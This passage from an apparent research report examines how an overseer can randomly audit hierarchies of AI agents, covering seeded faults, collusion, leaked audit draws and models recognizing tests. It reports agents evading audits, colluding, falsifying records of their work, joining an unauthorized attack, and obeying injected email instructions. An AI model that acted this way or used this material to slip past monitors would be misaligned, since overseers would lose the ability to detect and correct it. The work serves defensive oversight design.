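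De Alfaro and colleagues point out drawbacks of testing people with questions whose answers are already known. The questions take effort to prepare and use up working time, and people who compare notes may work out which ones are tests. The overseer can save working time by planting a small error in real work, so that the same audit also covers the subagent's work, but it has to keep the original and restore it afterwards.

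The other difficulty is keeping the planted faults secret. In Rahman's formal model, the owner occasionally asks the worker to shirk, and the scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor. An overseer can avoid this by planting the fault after the subagent has handed in its work, so that the subagent cannot reveal it. The overseer must also keep the original version from the supervisor, because comparing the two files would reveal the change. If all the planted faults are of one kind, the supervisor has a reason to look only for that kind.

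### Which level to pay for first

Suppose preparing a fault, re-checking a report and carrying out a skip-level audit each take one unit of the overseer's time. On a typical day, the overseer plants about seven faults among the 133 audited tasks and re-checks about six false alarms. Those 13 units ensure that 133 audits are done honestly, about ten per unit. If the overseer used the 13 units for skip-level audits instead, it would add only 1.3 percentage points to the audit rate.

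| How the overseer uses 30 units a day | Do the supervisors gain by auditing? | Audit rate for subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 audits of its own | They have no audits to do | 3% |
| 30 re-checks of the supervisors' 133 audits | Not if most tasks are sound | 3%, from the re-checks themselves |
| 7 seeded faults, 6 re-checks of reports and 17 skip-level audits | Yes | About 15% |

The overseer should test the supervisors fully before it does any skip-level audits. If it seeded half as many faults and kept the same penalties, skipping an audit would save a supervisor 1 in effort and add only about 0.5 in expected penalties, so all five supervisors would skip. An overseer with only eight units would do better to test three supervisors fully, at about 2.6 units each, and deter the 60 subagents under them. Once the supervisors are safely above their threshold, more seeded faults would not change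 their behavior, so the remaining time should go to skip-level audits.

The 17 skip-level audits give the overseer some margin above the subagents' threshold, and they still work if the supervisors fail. If the supervisors' audits were worthless and 5% of tasks contained violations, the skip-level audits would find at least one violation on about half of all days, with about a 97% chance of finding one within five days. Like second audits, skip-level audits should be done by a person or an unrelated model.

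This order assumes that the overseer can plant convincing faults and impose penalties that change the supervisors' behavior. If it can't do both, the supervisors' audits are unreliable however much it tests them, and it should directly audit the work that could do the most harm.

### Longer chains of supervision

A very large system might need several layers of supervisors, and control could weaken at each one. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), the economists Calvo and Wellisz found that this loss of control can limit the size of a firm if workers know when their superiors are checking them, but need not if they don't know.

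De Alfaro and colleagues reach a similarly hopeful conclusion for tasks with right answers. They arrange workers in a tree below a trusted supervisor. Each worker does one item in common with each of the workers directly below, who do not know which item it is. A worker whose answer differs from the superior's pays C. Everybody in the tree will keep errors below ε, provided ε is less than one half, if

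C ≥ k · |h′(ε)| / (1 − 2ε).

The divisor appears because a superior that makes mistakes sometimes penalizes right answers and accepts wrong ones. With an error rate of 10%, the penalty has to be 25% larger than under a superior that never errs. The formula does not include the depth of the tree. The trusted supervisor keeps the top level accurate, and each level does the same for the one below it, while the supervisor's workload stays constant.

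The workers have to know which level they are on. Otherwise they may all give the same answer to everything without doing the work, because each is more likely to be checked by another shirker than by the trusted overseer. In a system with 105 agents, of which the overseer checks five directly, an agent that did not know its level would put the chance of being checked by the overseer at less than 5%. An agent that knows it is on the second level can infer that its superior faces a trusted check and will probably be accurate, even without knowing who the superior is.

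Without a trusted check, graders who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can end up inflating grades. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students who graded each other's homework and were marked on how closely their grades matched the consensus. More and more students gave everyone top marks, and by the 13th assignment about 60% did so. Honest graders lost marks for disagreeing. Far fewer students inflated grades after the instructor announced a procedure to penalize it, but the procedure did not work and the students went back to inflating.

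Rewarding agreement can also discourage auditors from doing their work. Suppose the overseer has two supervisors audit the same sound task and rewards them for matching reports. If both skip the audit and report no problems, their reports always match. If both audit carefully, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the match rate falls to 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that better payment formulas cannot fully solve this problem. Essay graders can coordinate on features that take no effort to see, such as length or formatting. If a system has only their reports and does not know in advance how honest grades would be distributed, it cannot guarantee that every grader earns the most by grading honestly.

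Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method when a trusted grader is available for some of the work. With some probability, the system compares a report with the trusted grade and rewards agreement. Otherwise it gives a fixed reward. A grader's reward then doesn't depend on other graders, so coordinating with them brings no benefit. They proved that this method needs fewer trusted checks than existing schemes that combine trusted checks with peer comparison, even though it gives a stronger guarantee of honesty. In the running example, the overseer should therefore judge supervisors on seeded faults and re-checked reports, and ignore whether they agree with each other.

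### Collusion between levels

A supervisor might audit carefully and still hide what it finds. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) introduced the standard model, in which a supervisor and an agent can make a side deal at the principal's expense. The principal can always find a contract that leaves them nothing to gain from a deal, and do no worse than if it allowed one. But the contract must pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting as the agent would pay for silence.

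In the running example, a subagent loses its gain of 1 and incurs a penalty of 9 when a supervisor reports its violation. It would therefore give up as much as 10 to prevent the report, so the supervisor's reward for reporting would have to be at least 10. With a penalty of 99, the reward would have to be at least 100. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study this effect in a model of shareholders, a manager and an auditor. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager can offer, so maximum deterrence is undesirable even if auditing costs nothing and punishments have no upper limit. This is another reason not to rely on very large penalties and very few audits.

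Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but do not collude. Supervisor agents resemble internal auditors, and skip-level audits resemble external audits. However, 17 skip-level audits a day would do little to deter collusion, because a hidden violation would have only about a 1.4% chance of being detected. At that rate, without a reward for reporting, deterring a supervisor from colluding would require a penalty of about 725.

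Seeded faults protect better as long as the supervisor cannot consult the subagent. When the subagents mostly comply, nearly every fault a supervisor finds is planted. A supervisor that hid one would lose about 27, more than a subagent would offer as a bribe. The protection disappears if the subagent can tell the supervisor which faults are its own. The overseer should therefore block private messages between a subagent and the supervisor that audits it, and have supervisors audit work from other teams. AI agents have no money for bribes, but they can trade leniency, and the agents in Cahyono's experiment learned to accept each other's work without reading it.

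Collusion makes long chains of supervision much harder to sustain. In Strulovici (2021), *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, each monitor investigates the accusation made by the monitor before it, and any two neighbors can make a deal. Suppose a monitor earns 10 for an accusation, and the next monitor discovers a false one 80% of the time. The penalty for a false accusation must be at least 12.5 to stop the first monitor from inventing one. The second monitor must then earn at least 12.5 for exposing it, or it would take a bribe instead. The required reward grows by at least a quarter at each level and exceeds 90 after ten levels.

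Strulovici proves that if rewards have an upper limit and investigations sometimes fail, no monitor in such a chain investigates truthfully unless some monitors have ethical motives. The result for supervision trees is compatible with this because those trees have a trusted supervisor at the top and workers who do not make deals with their superiors. An overseer that wants many levels must ensure that both conditions hold. A hierarchy with one level of supervisors is easier to protect because the overseer can re-check every accusation itself.

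### Auditors who worked for the factories they audited

The best field evidence on checking auditors' work also comes from Gujarat, the state where more inspections barely reduced pollution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly.

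*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it according to the independent readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

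The researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. The auditors knew this percentage but not which readings the colleges would check. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

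False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of independent readings.

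Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who depends on a plant for future work benefits from a reputation for leniency even if someone repeats the readings. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

Re-checks worked here without seeded faults because pollution readings vary from plant to plant, so an auditor who never took the reading is likely to report it wrongly. Duflo and colleagues make this point when they compare their re-checks with Rahman's scheme. An overseer whose supervisors report only "violation" or "no violation" cannot expect re-checks to work as well.

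Supervisor agents may face a conflict of interest like the one Gujarat's auditors faced. If the overseer judges a supervisor by its team's output, reporting a violation makes the supervisor look worse. The overseer could assign each audit at random to a supervisor from another team, and give every supervisor enough time and computing power to do its audits properly.

### Rewarding AI workers and auditors together

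The joint training experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that the auditor's rewards need as much attention as the worker's. One model wrote a program or declined to answer, and a second model tried to write a test that the program would fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favoring those that had recently given the best results.

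At the start, 61.9% of the first model's responses were wrong programs. With adjustable rewards, the figure fell to 28.6%. It ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when only the first model was trained. On a separate set of 400 problems, the model trained with adjustable rewards gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under one of the fixed sets. But it solved fewer problems overall because it declined to answer much more often.

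The researchers trained each version only once, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They also had reference tests for every problem, so they knew whenever the auditor missed an error. An overseer without such tests would have to get this information from seeded faults or its own audits, and would have much less of it.

### When AI teams check less

AI agents may neglect checks even without a conflict of interest. In the hospital task described earlier, Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make teams as careful as a single agent. They gave each coder a reviewer, had coders review each other, and had the manager review everything. None of these reliably helped, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

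It worked better to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. The researchers also had the manager write a safety requirements document. The table compares these changes with an ordinary team. Its last column shows how much of the improvement the researchers could explain by whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

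| Arrangement | Increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 84% |
| One coder responsible for safety | 26 | 76% |
| A safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Both the responsible coder and the document | 32 | 62% |

The document seems to have made individual decisions more cautious without leading to more testing. Differences in testing and fixing explained the gap between teams and single agents less clearly in a second task, which was recommending news articles. All the agents were Claude models, so other models might respond differently.

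Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of agents write consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. In one variant, they added an ethics lead that was outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team. With Claude Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent. An overseer could similarly reserve some skip-level audits for the combined product, to find failures that no single agent's task covers.

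A supervisor agent can also cause the violation. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, such as stealing data. It compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent could delegate the task to another copy of the same model. The table shows how often the models carried out the whole task.

| Model | Single agent | Delegating pair |
|---|---|---|
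| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 20% | 4% |

The delegating agents also had instructions that pressured them to finish, so delegation may not explain the whole increase. Still, the results show that a second agent is not necessarily a safeguard. GPT-5 passed on a clearly harmful instruction in only 2% of cases and usually rewrote the task to remove the harmful part, but its subordinate still completed the harmful task 37% of the time.

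If a supervisor orders a violation, an audit that compares the subagent's work with the supervisor's instructions will find nothing wrong. A skip-level audit should therefore check both the work and the instructions against the overseer's rules.

Making supervisors answerable for what they delegate could help, but models respond to it very differently. Under a measure Ying and colleagues call accountability tracing, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on harmful instructions in 6% of cases, down from 65%, while the GPT-5 pair completed 53% of the harmful tasks, up from 37%. As with stated fines, the overseer should first test such a rule with the models in the roles they will have.

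## Keeping agents from predicting the next audit

A subagent that knows only the audit rate has a reason to comply on every task. If it also knows which tasks will be audited, it needs to comply only on those. Suppose the overseer in the running example audits 15% of tasks, slightly above the deterrence threshold of 13.2%, and the subagents can see which tasks were selected before they start. They comply on the 150 audited tasks and violate on the other 850, so the overseer loses 42,500 a day. Because the audits find no real violations, the policy appears fully effective.

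A partial leak can also destroy deterrence. Suppose a subagent gets a clue about each draw that is equally reliable whether or not an audit is coming. When the clue points to no audit, the subagent lowers its estimate of the risk and violates if the new estimate is below 13.2%. At an audit rate of 15%, a clue that is right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, is enough to make it violate. The clue has to be right 62% of the time at an audit rate of 20%, and 74% at 30%, so auditing well above the threshold gives some protection against leaks.

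*Blindfold* reports that Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, make deterrence conditional on keeping the audit draw secret until the agent acts. The draw doesn't have to stay secret after the agent hands in its work, because the agent can no longer change that work in response.

### Drawing after the work is fixed

The simplest protection is to make the random draw for an audit only after a subagent has handed in its work, so the subagent cannot learn the result beforehand. Zhu, Zuo and Sun recommend this in *Blindfold* wherever an audit can wait. Irreversible actions that the overseer checks every time don't need this protection, because they involve no draw.

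Some sampled audits cannot be postponed until the work is finished. An auditor may have to run a second copy of a task alongside the original, or judge the work against data that the overseer isn't allowed to store. A system that asks a person to approve a sample of actions also has to choose the sample before the actions take effect.

For these cases, the researchers suggest running the audit silently, so that the agent gets the same response with or without it. If the agent has to see requests for approval, the system should show them at a rate that does not depend on the audit draw. When a task includes several sensitive actions, a new draw for each one prevents clues about earlier draws from revealing the next. If the system chooses audits by a fixed rule, as BRA-Audit does, it should combine the rule with a secret random key so that agents cannot predict its choices.

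The researchers tested a silent audit on a security gate for an assistant that handles email and calendars. In 1,000 pairs of otherwise identical runs, the audit never changed the gate's decision or the recorded part of its response. But it added about 7 milliseconds, roughly doubling the median response time, and the timestamps in the tools' output were precise enough for a classifier to tell audited runs from unaudited ones almost perfectly.

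Padding the response times reduced this leak but didn't reliably eliminate it, while rounding the timestamps to whole seconds nearly eliminated it. The leak occurred because this gate was designed to do the extra work before the action took effect. Other systems may leak less, or in different ways.

Shared computers can also reveal information about the draw. Suppose audits run while the subagents are still working, and each subagent can see how many of the 100 tasks in progress are under audit. It would estimate its own audit risk as that number divided by 100. At an audit rate of 15%, the number is 13 or lower about 35% of the time, and all 100 subagents would then gain by violating. Making a separate draw for each action does not prevent this. The overseer has to isolate the tasks from each other, add dummy work that hides the audits, or wait to audit until the subagents have finished.

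### What a leak does to the estimate

A leaked draw also makes the estimated violation rate too low. Let D measure how well the agent can distinguish audited from unaudited work before it acts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If auditors recognize every violation they examine, the true rate can exceed the average estimate by at most

(1 − q)D.

In a simulation with a 20% audit rate, an agent that was given the result of every audit draw attempted a violation in 79.2% of episodes, but the estimated violation rate was zero.

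They then tested whether a real model would exploit a leak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini read emails containing malicious instructions, some of which told it to hold back if it saw an audit notice. In 136 cases where the model had proved vulnerable, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a notice and 54% of the time with one. When the instructions did not mention the notice, the success rate fell from 83% to 76%, which could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a model can follow an order to avoid audits, but not that it will avoid them on its own initiative.

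Even this modest response invalidated the estimate. In a live run of 4,000 episodes with visible notices, the agent attempted a violation in 20.5% of episodes, which exceeded the estimated upper limit of 19.0%. With silent audits, the upper limit stayed above the true rate throughout.

More auditing does not fix the estimate. In simulations based on the same model's behavior, raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% made the upper limit fail after about 1,600 episodes instead of 4,900. The extra audits narrowed the margin of error faster than they reduced the bias, so the overseer became confident in a wrong estimate sooner.

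### What an agent gains by counting audits

An agent may also predict the next audit from past ones. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Melvin Dresher analyzed a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods. The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The agent can violate at most once, and it sees whether the inspector came in the first period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the agent complies throughout. The agent's score is the negative of the inspector's. The table shows the inspector's score for each pair of choices in the first period.

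| | Agent complies in the first period | Agent violates in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in the first period | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector uses its only inspection in the first period and the agent complies, the agent can safely violate in the second, so the score is −1. If the inspector waits and the agent complies, the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the agent complies again and the score is 0.

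Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects first. Its average score is −p if the agent complies in the first period, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the agent violates. The agent will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best to make them equal:

−p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 1/3.

The game is therefore worth −1/3 to the inspector and 1/3 to the agent.

If the agent cannot tell whether the inspector came in the first period, the inspector can pick each period with probability 1/2. A violation in either period is then as likely to fail as to succeed, so the agent gains nothing on average. Knowing whether the inspector came in the first period raises the agent's expected payoff by 1/3.

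This advantage remains even if the inspector announces the schedule. In the version with commitment that von Stengel analyzes, the agent complies only while inspections remain. With probability 1/3, the inspector uses its only inspection in the first period and can do nothing about a violation in the second.

The same paper extends the game to agents that can commit more than one violation. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, the best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector can follow it without knowing how many violations it has missed.

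### Fixed quotas and independent draws

The inspector in Dresher's game could solve the problem by tossing a coin in each period and inspecting if it lands heads. The inspector would still make one inspection on average, but the agent could not use a first inspection to predict a second. The drawback is that the inspector would sometimes need two inspections and sometimes none.

Suppose each subagent in the running example remembers its ten daily tasks and sees each audit when it happens. If the overseer audits exactly two of the ten, chosen at random, the subagent faces no more audits that day after the second one, with an average of 2.7 tasks left. Violations on those tasks alone would cause the overseer a loss of about 13,300 a day across the 100 subagents. The subagent may also have a reason to violate before the second audit. If the first audit falls on the first task, the chance that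 the overseer will audit the next one drops to one in nine, or 11%, which is below the threshold.

If the overseer instead audits each task independently with a probability of 20%, the next task always has a 20% chance of being audited, and the subagent never gains by violating. The daily number of audits varies, but usually stays between about 175 and 225. An overseer that needs exactly 200 audits can draw the tasks after all the day's work is in, when the subagents can no longer react.

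Subagents that start each task with a fresh context cannot count audits in this way, so a fixed quota does less harm. The risk returns if they share notes or keep a memory file, or if a supervisor agent that runs all day can see its whole team's audits.

With independent draws at a rate of 20%, about one subagent in nine goes a whole day without an audit. To limit these gaps, an overseer could schedule an extra review for any subagent it has not audited recently, but it should keep the random draws as well. If scheduled reviews replaced the draws, a subagent could predict when it would not be audited.

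*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) compares random inspections with scheduled ones. In its model, a firm's hidden effort affects its quality over time, and inspections both motivate the firm and reveal its quality to others. Random inspections are suited to motivating the firm because it always has a reason to make an effort. With a fixed schedule, its motivation is weakest just after a review, when the next one is furthest away. Scheduled reviews can be better when the main purpose is to keep information up to date and the firm needs little extra motivation. When both purposes matter, the best policy can be to have a period without inspections after each one, followed by random inspections at a constant rate.

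A quiet period with no audits would be risky for subagents. A firm's quality changes slowly, so its effort today still affects what an inspector finds later. But a subagent can break a rule on one task and do perfect work on the next, and an audit of the second task would not detect the violation.

### Fish vendors who learned the schedule

A field experiment in Chile shows how people adapt to predictable inspections. The government bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) randomly varied inspections across 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited 83 circuits, following a predictable schedule in 39 and an unpredictable one in 44. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure illegal sales, surveyors posed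 as shoppers and tried to buy hake.

Predictable visits became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to days and markets the inspectors would not cover. Unpredictable visits worked better but cost more, because inspectors had to be available for longer.

More frequent visits reduced illegal sales by less than weekly visits did. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain that a visit makes vendors think another is more likely, which deters them, but vendors also learn from it how inspectors search. Many vendors stopped displaying hake and sold it from hidden stocks instead.

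In a simulation of 30 periods, raising the chance of a visit from 30% to 50% reduced sales at first, increased them between about the 12th and 24th periods, and reduced them again in the long run. The experiment lasted only a month, so it could not test the long-run prediction.

A campaign that told consumers about the ban worked almost as well as inspections. In a 2019 version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimated that it had two-thirds of the benefit of the most effective inspection scheme. Vendors could learn to hide fish from inspectors, but that did not help them if fewer people wanted to buy it.

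An overseer of AI agents has to keep secret both the random draw that selects what to audit and the methods auditors use to find violations. If subagents can see those methods, they may learn from frequent audits what the auditors miss. After an audit, the overseer can explain which rule a subagent broke without revealing which check exposed it. It should also vary the checks, so that a subagent that avoids one doesn't automatically avoid the rest.

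### Fixed and rotating police checkpoints

In the Indian state of Rajasthan, police and researchers tested whether drivers would learn to avoid checks for drunk driving. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot with 40 police stations and a larger experiment with 183. Some stations always held checkpoints at the best location for catching drunk drivers. Others moved them at random among the three best locations, and a control group held almost none.

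Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the three months after it. Most of the improvement came from the stations with rotating checkpoints.

| | Rotating checkpoints | Fixed checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at night | 35% fewer | No significant change |
| Deaths at night | 36% fewer (p < 0.08) | No significant change |
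| Effect of more frequent checks on drunk drivers caught per night | None | Fewer caught |
| Drunk drivers at a final check on the second-best road | 63% fewer | 32% fewer |

The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but the detailed results give them for both groups combined. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

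The police caught about 10% fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed checkpoints, even though these were in the best location. That difference could be due to chance. Drivers apparently found other routes. Some also seem to have concluded that the whole area had become riskier, since fewer of them turned up even on a road the police had not checked before. This effect lasted only about 39 days.

J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that daytime accidents rose by almost 10% around rotating checkpoints, though the increase was not statistically significant. Some people may have evaded the checkpoints by drinking and driving earlier in the day. An overseer should still let its random checks fall at any hour and on any kind of work, because if checks only rotate among a few known places, agents can misbehave elsewhere without being checked.

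Banerjee and colleagues also used the data to model how drivers learn. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days and been spread across several roads, to convince drivers that the police were checking everywhere. If drivers had known from the start how intense and how long the campaign would be, the best one would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

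This supports telling subagents the audit rate, because people who have to learn it from experience may need many checks before they believe it. It also shows that random rotation is not always best. When drivers already know the policy, the police may do better to concentrate on one road, as in the crackdowns discussed earlier.

### When agents share what they learn

Fish vendors and drivers learned mostly from their own experience, but AI agents may be able to learn from thousands of others within hours. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their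 main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

Clark describes another case, in which researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used the board to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. An overseer should therefore not rely on isolation alone to stop subagents from comparing their experiences.

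Subagents can share their audit experience without weakening deterrence. In the running example, one subagent learns little about the audit rate from ten tasks, and at a rate of 15% it has about a 20% chance of seeing no audits. If the 100 subagents pool a day's experience, they can estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. This helps an overseer that has committed to a rate above the threshold. If the draws are independent, the pooled record does not help subagents predict the next one.

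Sharing is dangerous when the record contains a pattern. The subagents could find out that nobody audits a certain kind of task, that auditors never recognize a certain kind of violation, that the day's audit quota is nearly used up, or that violations have no consequences. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to model how agents decide whether to join an attack. The model does not include learning, but the paper points out that agents who saw others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. The possibility of detection would then deter them less and less unless they saw some attackers get caught.

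The overseer can meet both needs by publishing only totals, after a delay. A weekly count of audits and confirmed violations would show that the threat is real without revealing which tasks the overseer chose or how the auditors examined them. The detailed records should stay where agents cannot read or change them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, at least a fifth of the agents seemed interested in altering the records of their own work, and roughly 7% of those records included faked tool calls.

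*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar separation for monitors during tests. The monitor should not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or save its findings where the agent can find them. Some agents may still recognize that they are being observed, so the other safeguards have to work even when they do.

### When models recognize a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) evaluates a method meant to reduce covert misbehavior, but the results are hard to interpret because the models might have behaved better simply from recognizing the tests. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that a Gemini model raised the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs.

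Agents that suspect they are being watched do not always behave better. *Deviant Machines* also notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more candid when told that nobody was watching. And many agents that cheat may not think about detection at all. In the experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents considered whether they would be caught in only 35% of the episodes where they cheated. A secret draw cannot deter an agent that never considers being caught, although the audit can still catch the violation and provide a training signal.

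Training can make a model's behavior depend more on whether it is being monitored. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures this dependence by subtracting a model's compliance rate on unmonitored tasks from its rate on monitored ones. The researchers rewarded models for following a company policy that conflicted with helping users. A model inclined to help users can earn the full reward by complying only when monitored, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit.

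A model can learn such a habit only if it can tell monitored work from unmonitored work. If the overseer audits real tasks and chooses them at random after the subagent has finished, the subagent sees the same thing in both cases. This is an important advantage over artificial tests, which a model may recognize as contrived. A model may also recognize seeded faults, so the overseer should plant them in real work and make them resemble faults that subagents actually produce.

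### Discipline from uncertainty

Being unable to tell a test from real work can improve a model's behavior. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal that cannot punish an AI agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. The agent is either aligned, and always chooses the good action, or misaligned. If deployed, a misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets nothing if it is not deployed.

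Before deciding, the principal runs N tests that look exactly like the real task and erases the agent's memory after each one. The agent knows these rules but never knows which stage it is in, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability g every time. Suppose the principal deploys only an agent that passes every test. The misaligned agent's expected payoff is then

g^N · (R(1 − g) − g).

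The first factor is the chance of passing all the tests, and the second is the average payoff from deployment. The payoff is highest when

g = (N/(N + 1)) · (R/(R + 1)).

If R is 4 and there is one test, a misaligned agent chooses the good action 40% of the time. With nine tests, it chooses the good action 72% of the time but passes all nine only about 5% of the time. The tests keep out most misaligned agents and improve the behavior of those that get through. If the agent could recognize the tests, it would pass them all and then always choose the bad action.

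A principal that values the good action highly enough may prefer to deploy even misaligned agents and rely on this discipline, which in the example would lead them to choose the good action up to 80% of the time. The principal gets the maximum discipline only if it commits in advance to how it will use the test results. It can screen out misaligned agents without this commitment. Chen and colleagues show that a committed principal can also screen them out when agents get imperfect clues about which stage they are in, provided it runs enough tests.

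If the principal cannot erase the agent's memory, it can randomize the number of tests instead. This works as well as erasing memory if the principal can commit to a testing policy, but without commitment the tests become useless.

Subagents that start each task with a fresh context already meet the model's assumption about memory. The model also assumes that the agent plans ahead and understands the rules, and that tests look exactly like real work, which is harder to achieve. An overseer who audits real work has less to simulate, because the task is always real and the subagent is unsure only whether anyone will check it.

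## Measuring whether the audits work and correcting the rates

Suppose the overseer in the running example completes 133 random audits in a day and confirms no violations. The subagents may all be complying, the auditors may be missing violations, or violations may be occurring in kinds of work that nobody audits. The audit record is the same in all three cases, so the overseer needs other measurements to tell them apart.

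### Missed audits and clean audits

A task can have no finding because it passed an audit or because nobody audited it. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, shows why the difference matters. In the model, a firm and an inspector meet repeatedly, and neither knows the other's type. The firm either always complies or violates whenever it would benefit. The inspector either can audit often if it makes the effort or has the capacity for only a few audits. Both see whether an audit takes place, and a detected violation ends the relationship.

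A period without an audit gives no information about the firm, but it raises the probability that the inspector has low capacity. A clean audit is evidence about both the inspector and the firm, because the inspector managed to carry it out and the firm passed.

In one of Lukyanov's examples, an inspector with low capacity audits 2% of the time and a capable one up to 80%. Audits find 90% of violations, and the firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught, so in a single period it takes an audit rate of about 22% to deter the firm. If the firm thinks both kinds of inspector are equally likely and assumes that a capable one audits at the full 80%, it expects an audit rate of 41%. After one period without an audit, the odds that the inspector has low capacity rise from 1 to 0.98/0.2 = 4.9, and the expected rate falls to 15%, below that threshold. An audit that found no violation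 would instead have raised the expected rate to 78%.

Once firms expect audits to be rare enough, every firm not committed to compliance violates. Frequent violations make audits more worthwhile, so a capable inspector makes its best effort, but firms still doubt they will be audited. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Further periods without an audit deepen the trap, even though the inspector is no less able to audit.

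A firm that cares about the future may comply for longer, since it would lose all its later gains if caught. If both sides value the next period half as much as the current one, 61 missed audits in a row are enough to guarantee the trap, but the proof requires 9,892 if they value it 99% as much. The trap may begin sooner, and a clean audit can interrupt the run, so these numbers are not forecasts.

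Subagents that read the published audit record could draw similar conclusions, which is another reason for the record to count completed audits as well as violations. A reliable minimum audit rate also helps. Lukyanov compares two systems that both audit 11.2% of the time on average. In the first, the two kinds of inspector audit at 10% and 70%, and in the second at about 10.6% and 40%. One missed audit lowers the expected rate to 10.4% in the first system but only to 11.0% in the second.

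The model also gives a reason to distrust long clean records. Inspectors with low capacity rarely end a relationship with a firm, so the violating firms that survive are increasingly those with such inspectors. Likewise, a team with no confirmed violations may be honest, or its auditor may be careless. An overseer that kept only the supervisors with clean records would tend to keep the careless ones.

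### Estimating the violation rate

The estimate should come from random audits alone, because work that a monitor flags contains more violations than usual. For a similar reason, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends choosing some audits at random, or at random within each unit of the organization, so that managers can track trends.

If a share v of tasks contains violations and the audits are perfect, n random audits find none with probability (1 − v)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of v at which this probability is only 5%:

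v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The shortcut works for samples larger than about 30.

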